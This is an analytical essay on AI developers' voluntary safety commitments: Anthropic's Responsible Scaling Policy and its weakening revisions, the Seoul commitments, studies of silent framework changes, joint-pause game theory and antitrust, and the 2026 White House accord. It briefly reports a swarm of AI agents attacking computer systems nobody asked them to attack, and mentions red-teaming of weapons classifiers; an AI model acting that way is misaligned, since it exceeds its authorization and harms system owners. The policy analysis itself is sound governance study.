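Anthropic called the document its Responsible Scaling Policy. Scaling means training models with more computing power and data, which had been the most reliable way to make them more capable. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the day. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed some ability to act autonomously. Each level had its own requirements for preventing theft and misuse of the model. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

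The trigger was a series of tests, which Anthropic promised to run every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in method) had grown fourfold. The tests had to give a warning while a model's effective compute could still grow sixfold without the model becoming dangerous. Since six is more than four, a model that passed one round should still have been safe at the next.

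Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment or both if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. On paper, this made caution the default, because Anthropic would eventually have had to stop the work if it neglected the safeguards.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which Anthropic's own AI might help prevent. The company would do this only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

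Anthropic also had a much larger way out of its promise, because its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who help choose its directors. Anthropic itself ran the tests and decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic recalls hoping that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards sooner and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It also expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. Anthropic had therefore promised to stop unless it met conditions that it suspected it could not meet by itself. California's utilities were in a similar position with nuclear waste, but they had not volunteered for it and could not change the law.

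### An exit for competition

Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a much wider escape clause, again in a footnote. If another developer reached or was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

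The 2023 clause was meant for an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic would have had to consult governments before using it. Under the new clause, it was enough for a competitor to be careless, and Anthropic would decide whether one was. Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of a university that sees no point in waiting once a rival laboratory has begun the same experiments. Karnofsky had suggested a similar clause for AI developers that year, so the idea was not unique to Anthropic.

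The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes other changes from 2024. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now trigger further testing instead of ASL-3. The company also dropped the fixed sixfold margin, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. One change was arguably stricter, since staff now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold instead of relying only on a set list of tests.

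Anthropic also admitted that in the first year it had finished one round of tests three days late, run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of these lapses had created much risk, and it dealt with several of them by relaxing the rule. Each decision may have been sensible, but Anthropic was in the unusual position of being able to relax rules it had broken.

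In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. The change also allowed it to reach ASL-3 without having worked out what ASL-4 would require.

### The test of May 2025

The policy's one large test came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give significant help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that the model could do so, but it acted as if the threshold had been crossed. The safeguards included tighter security around the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material.

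Anthropic did not need to pause, because the safeguards were ready. It later wrote that it could introduce them on its own at a reasonable cost. The promise therefore affected what the company built, but nobody learned whether it would have made the company hold back a finished model while competitors went ahead.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. The standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government or under pressure from one. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that amateurs were more likely to get help with a weapon by tricking the public model into answering than by obtaining a stolen copy, and that the few employees who might be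 able to steal the model added little to the risk.

The argument is plausible, but it applied just as well when Anthropic wrote the standard the previous October. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained that the company had quietly weakened its requirements a week before announcing that it met them. Anthropic did record the change in its changelog, as a minor revision. The main question about the test is whether Anthropic would have met the earlier wording in time, and the answer is unclear.

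### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

A different threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company said that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following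 them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

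Another reason was that the thresholds had turned out blurry. Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, and the better studies took so long that more powerful models came out before the studies were finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but saying that it could not rule out the risk was not very persuasive. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

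Some of the later safeguards might have been impossible as well. RAND, an American research institute, had described a security level called SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

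Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also worried that if declaring a threshold crossed could force a company to stop, its staff would have a strong motive to find that their models fall short of it, or that their safeguards are good enough. Such a promise could therefore lead the company to assess risks less honestly. Something similar may have happened in Sweden, where a new government approved the waste plan despite discouraging results from test drilling.

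These are serious arguments, but the one about competition is too broad. Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use it, and most probably do believe that. If they all use it, none of them stops. The argument about incentives is better, although it could equally be a reason to let someone else judge the thresholds.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Much of the August report, *Risk Report* (2026), argues for numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In one section, Claude reviews the report's assessment of the risks Claude poses.

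The company also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. It does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken one just because it cannot meet it. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

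Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their opinion, but they cannot block anything. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

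The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the trust must also approve the assessment. This check is useful because it applies to the argument Anthropic would most likely use to go ahead with a dangerous model.

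### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay. They are in Appendix A of the policy and depend on what its competitors are doing. In the current text, Anthropic makes these promises:

| Situation | Evidence required | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
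| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly more, and that Anthropic could match it at similar cost | Make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily delay |

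When Anthropic is ahead, it has to judge whether its own model is highly capable, how close its rivals are and whether its lead is still significant. It knows a great deal about its own model but little about its rivals' unreleased ones. The promise applies only if the evidence is clear, so Anthropic may go ahead if it is unsure about its rivals. Pausing also shrinks the lead that the promise depends on. If Anthropic is four months ahead and the missing safeguard needs a year, the duty to wait lasts at most about four months, because by then the lead is gone.

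The promise that applies when competitors have strong safeguards also depends on Anthropic's judgment of their safety, "as far as we can tell". The evidence has to cover every relevant competitor, so one careless company near the frontier is enough to cancel the promise. It might still help a group of companies that were all willing to be careful, but one of them would have to go first, because none would be bound if each waited for strong evidence that the others were already safe.

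The commitment to copy a better safeguard is the easiest for outsiders to check, at least if the competitor has published the details. It is also the only one of the three that never requires a delay.

If Anthropic and two rivals were all about three months from a highly capable model, and one rival had poor safeguards, neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not every competitor would be safe. This situation is dangerous, and it is roughly what Anthropic expected when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but this is a statement of intent.

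### What readers believed and what the text allowed

Critics of the rewrite complained, with some basis, that Anthropic's staff had for years described the policy as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, published an essay about responsible scaling policies titled "RSPs are pauses done right". He argued that people who wanted a pause should campaign for such policies, because they specify when a company must stop and what would allow it to resume. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would stop when its policy required it to.

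Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily have thought the company was making commitments it could not later abandon, or in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

He is right that the board could always amend the policy. His point about other developers fits the 2024 footnote better than the 2023 one, which was about something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. For its first 13 months, then, the policy had no exception for ordinary competition, and readers were right to think Anthropic had promised to stop even if its rivals did not. That stopped being true in October 2024, but the change appeared only in a footnote. The new footnote applied only if a rival had crossed a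 threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards, so it did not cover what happened in February 2026. Anthropic withdrew the promise by using its general power to rewrite the policy.

The belief that Anthropic would pause was probably valuable to the company while it lasted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Nobody has shown how many came because of the promise to pause. But if the promise did attract staff, or made legislators feel less need for a law, Anthropic kept those benefits after withdrawing it.

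In *Time* magazine, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change. He said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the magazine he worried that without thresholds that require a clear response, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

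Williams and Freund, of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, have more mixed views. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it will not follow. They value the new reports and roadmap, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

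I think the best argument for the rewrite is that it was honest. A company that expects to break its promise does less harm by saying so in advance, because others can then stop relying on it. Anthropic also withdrew its promise openly, as California's legislators would have to do with their nuclear law. But this defends only how the company left the commitment. It does not show that the commitment was ever credible, and it is rather poor evidence that the next one will be.

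### Did the threat of a pause force preparation?

Defenders of the original policy can argue that it worked without a pause, because the threat of one made Anthropic prepare early. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers by requiring them before it could launch a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later introduced similar classifiers. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

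Most of the evidence about what happened inside Anthropic comes from the company itself, which had reason to want its policy to look useful. Anthropic might also have built the classifiers without the policy, since a terrorist attack planned with Claude's help would have been ruinous for the company. Still, the claim is believable, because staff at a fast-growing company have many things to do, and a safeguard that can hold up a launch is likely to get people and money. Sweden's power companies hired 450 experts for much the same reason.

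The threat of a pause seems to have worked only where Anthropic could build the safeguard in time, as it did with classifiers. It narrowed the standard for insider threats shortly before the deadline and dropped the requirement for the security that later models might need. Anthropic thus weakened its promise where waiting might have become expensive. Employees who have seen a company rewrite a requirement it might not meet will probably worry less about a threat to delay the next launch.

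The easier work may also get done without a threat. Anthropic was working under a roadmap with no penalty for being late, and it finished its classifier-testing system early. But this was only one goal, which Anthropic chose and graded itself, and the company had been moderately confident of meeting it from the start.

### A threshold crossed by forecast

The definition of "highly capable" became important in the second half of 2026. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. This can happen if Claude could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has contributed substantially to doubling the pace of progress.

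In Anthropic's example of a doubling in pace, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold improvement. Twice that pace means making two years' progress in one, so the improvement would have to be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, made the threshold harder to cross in one respect. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI's help, and AI kept it at the usual pace, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though AI had doubled the speed of progress. The company wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI ever faster, and steady progress would not be a sign of that. This is a fair reason, but it also meant that Anthropic was changing its own threshold just as it was getting close to it.

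In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97. Even though the trigger included a number, there was still room to disagree about whether it had been met, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

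Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and still did not think its newest released model had met it. Zinner points out that forecasts are useful because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

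The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Under version 2.2, a model that could speed up AI research this dramatically would have required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had never fully defined. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold leads to more reporting, some ambitious plans and possibly outside review, and the company announced the crossing early. But the announcement may have had more to do with securities law than with the policy, since a company selling shares to the public can get into legal trouble if it leaves out an important risk.

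The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead covers models it "will imminently develop", so the declaration may have partly met its conditions. But the company would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So the promise to delay probably did not apply.

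### A delay that nobody could have demanded

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

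Anthropic concluded that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and stopped until they were better, which looks a lot like what it promised in 2023. But as far as anyone outside can tell, its policy at the time did not require it to stop. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it still listed version 3.4 as the current text on 2 December.

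The old promise could still have been useful even though Anthropic paused without it, because a company that chooses its own delay also chooses when it ends. In his paragraph on the decision, Amodei mentions "a higher standard of alignment and security" without defining it, and Anthropic will judge in January whether it has met that standard. Amodei still considers pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable". In September he called on the industry to slow down, and he has since proposed laws that would block dangerous models until safety catches up.

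Waiting may have been less damaging to Anthropic than it seemed in February. ABC News reports that the company's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors did not panic. Anthropic was also under unusual pressure to show restraint. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. A company facing this much criticism has more to lose by going ahead, whatever its policy requires.

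It is also unclear how much has stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Amodei's paragraph is about pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes that paragraph. One reader there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on later stages of training. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the delay as a cover for racing ahead.

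Outsiders may soon be better able to find out. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with much the same access as employees. These evaluators could at least see whether Anthropic's computers are in use.

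## Joint promises by AI developers, from Seoul to the White House accord

Anthropic withdrew most of its promise to pause because it did not want to stop while its competitors carried on. If all the leading developers promised to stop together, none would need to fear this. They came closest to such a promise in May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy models that they could not make safe enough. Each company then wrote its own rules for keeping the promise, many of them vague. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers called for a slower pace, and six companies signed an accord at the White House, but neither the call nor the accord obliges anyone to stop.

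### What the companies promised in Seoul

The first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later. Each company agreed to name thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. It also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

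This conditional commitment was unusually broad because it covered development as well as release and made no exception for companies with careless rivals. But each signatory set its own thresholds and judged whether it was below them. Nobody was assigned to inspect the companies, and breaking the promise carried no penalty. Signatories could also change their approach, as long as they explained the changes publicly.

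By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. None of the 12 was Chinese.

### How four developers worded the duty to stop

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model with "Critical" capabilities, its highest level of danger, until it had specified what safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI could end this halt by finishing a document, as the US government could during its pauses on virus research. But the framework also requires OpenAI to have those safeguards in place while development continues.

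Google DeepMind made a looser commitment. In 2024 it said that if a model came close to a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other precautions. In 2025 it instead promised a "response plan" and approval by an internal body before general release.

Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. xAI's framework of August 2025 set some of the clearest numerical conditions for releasing a model, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. But its strongest measure was to shut down a system temporarily if running it made a catastrophe materially more likely, which applies only after the system has been built.

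Several of these companies also left themselves room to respond to rivals. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said only that whether it applied its own rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta didn't need a separate clause because its rules depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a harm, which is unlikely if a rival's model already enables it.

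The reasoning is the same as in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, and it could weaken every developer's standards. If three developers each measure a model's danger against what is already on the market, the first careless release makes the danger added by the next model look small, and the danger added by the one after that look smaller still. The Seoul text had no such exception, but it let companies set their own thresholds, which could include one.

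### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have scored higher without inventing new methods.

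The best framework scored 50 percent on halting development, and eight of the 12 scored 25 percent or less. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like a pause, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard to tell when a duty to stop would begin. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

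The scores cover only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The team works at SaferAI, which had proposed the ideal framework behind the criteria, and a different ideal would have produced different totals. But the finding about discretion doesn't depend much on the weights, because a company that says it "may" pause has not promised to do so.

### How the promises changed

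A review at a single point in time also can't show whether a promise lasts. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the same 12 companies' frameworks that he could retrieve and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions by seven companies. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

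Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for models that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The later version of the threshold kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the number, though the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, just under half of all material changes weakened a commitment. Zhu also counts each commitment once, so losing a duty to stop development counts the same as losing a minor reporting duty. The figure is good evidence that companies often loosen existing commitments, but it can't show whether the frameworks as a whole became less protective.

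Zhu then asked whether a reader of the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of each change. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes in total.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Strict measure | Lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | Announced | Announced |
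| What kind of commitment changed, but not how | 134 | Silent | Announced |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | Silent | Silent |

The strict measure counts partial announcements as silent, which gives a rate of (134 + 118) / 392, or 64 percent. The lenient measure does not, which gives 118 / 392, or 30 percent. Under the strict measure, companies were silent about 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. These figures exclude xAI's four revisions because the company published no account of any of them.

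Both rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company changes three related commitments and mentions only one, counting each commitment separately gives two silent changes, but someone who counts the whole passage as one change might call it announced. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and to check it. No other person coded the changes independently. When he had the models code everything again, they agreed well with one another but less well with his earlier decisions on what companies had announced, because they classed more changes as partly announced. He re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from silent to partly announced, which lowers the lenient rate but not the strict one. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They largely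 agreed with him on which changes were material and on their direction, but agreement on announcements fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

The 75 percent therefore seems more reliable than the 64 percent. Models from the same family may also share mistakes, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu found many weakened commitments at Anthropic, however, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain publicly any changes to their approach, and even the lenient rate suggests that many of these explanations were incomplete.

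### Did companies keep an earlier set of promises?

There is some evidence of how companies have acted on the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of 16 companies, the researchers looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The 16 were the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, and Apple lowest with 13 percent.

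The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. A company scored zero if it had published nothing relevant, which doesn't necessarily mean its security was poor, since there are good reasons to keep security details private. Some of the 11 also hardly developed models of their own. The companies had promised public reports on their models, but not on how they kept the other commitments.

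The low scores are weak evidence that companies broke their promises and stronger evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they had, since the White House had set up no way to monitor them. The high scores don't show that the promises changed what companies did, because a company that published a safety test in 2024 might have done so anyway. The study recommends that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

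### "I will if you will"

A company that fears being overtaken can promise to stop if its rivals stop too. Suppose two developers would each gain 3 if both paused and 1 if both continued. If one secretly continued while the other paused, the one that continued would gain 4 and the other nothing. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would gain more by cheating while the other paused.

Now suppose each promises to pause only while the other does, and has a chance d of catching a cheat early enough to resume without loss, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + d on average, and keeping the promise is worth 3. The promise is worth keeping if

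3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d, or d ≥ 1/3

Detection doesn't need to be perfect, but if a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, the developers would need to catch cheats at least 78 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why verification has to improve as AI becomes more valuable.

Even with good verification, a joint promise needs a rule for when it takes effect, because otherwise each developer can wait for the others. Treaties often take effect once a certain number of states have joined. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons required ratification by three named governments and 40 others, and took effect in 1970. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect. A pause that required every developer in the world to join could also never begin, but if only two were enough to start it, they might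 be exposed to competition from the rest.

Developers also need legal permission to coordinate. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a joint pause takes that form. He compares versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and others stop work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, much higher if the companies sign an agreement, and in between if each has a separate contract with the same auditor.

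Features such as notification, verification and penalties make a pause dependable, but they are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. Safety may not be an adequate defence under antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected that defence from an engineers' association, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of cheap engineering. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would face years of litigation and possibly triple damages to find out. A law that required developers to stop would largely remove the problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

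### Anthropic's call for an option to pause

In June 2026 Anthropic, worried about AI systems that could build their own successors, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if developers could verify one another's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

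This is close to "I will if you will", but "we expect" makes it a forecast. The verification systems it relied on did not exist, so even this weak commitment could not yet take effect. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges, but it did not propose answers. It promised to research the question and organise discussions.

Anthropic acknowledged that verification would be difficult, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who secretly continued development could take the lead. It added that inspection systems for weapons took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long. OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

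In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, had already asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

### Four chief figures agree in one day

Attitudes had changed by September, after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents spent part of the summer attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a warning about human extinction. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he said that pacing did not mean halting training. Within nine hours, Musk had written "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and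 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Amodei made one firm commitment, to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic. He then wanted developers in democracies to agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The last step he wanted was some coordination with authoritarian states. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Hassabis made no specific commitments for their companies in their statements, and Hassabis said the details still needed work.

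Nobody promised to slow down by a specific amount, so rivals had nothing to match and evaluators had nothing to check. The evaluators could still matter a great deal, because they could provide the verification a later promise would need.

Altman also said that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This is consistent with Felstead's analysis, since the law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Such decisions may encourage rivals to do the same, but each company remains free to resume whenever it likes.

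Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A slowdown might help preserve its lead. That is a good reason to have someone other than the leading company set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### The White House accord

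On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. The controls include monitoring what models can do and how well their behavior matches what was intended, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

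The accord initially had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with a White House task force in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee.

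These are ordinary tasks with deadlines, so they are easier to check than most of the Seoul promises. Anyone can find out, for example, whether a company has announced a timetable. But none of them is a conditional commitment, because no finding by the auditor would require a company to hold back a model. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing its work.

Companies may still take the accord seriously, since the government is a customer and could regulate them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. On the same day, however, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", which made a penalty for ignoring the accord seem less likely. The companies were also already taking some of the steps or had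 promised to.

### The objection about China

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, raised it on the day of the four statements. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was just an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

Amodei accepts much of the objection. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or projects in China will pull ahead. Without an agreement with China, developers couldn't wait for a safeguard that took longer than the lead. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead has the same limit. Since nobody knows the exact lead, developers would probably want to delay for much less time than it allows.

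He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. A limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves could apply to both countries, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. His argument seems right if both sides observe the limit. If only one does, a small difference in speed could add up quickly. Such a limit would also be particularly hard to verify.

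Amodei therefore ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit harder still.

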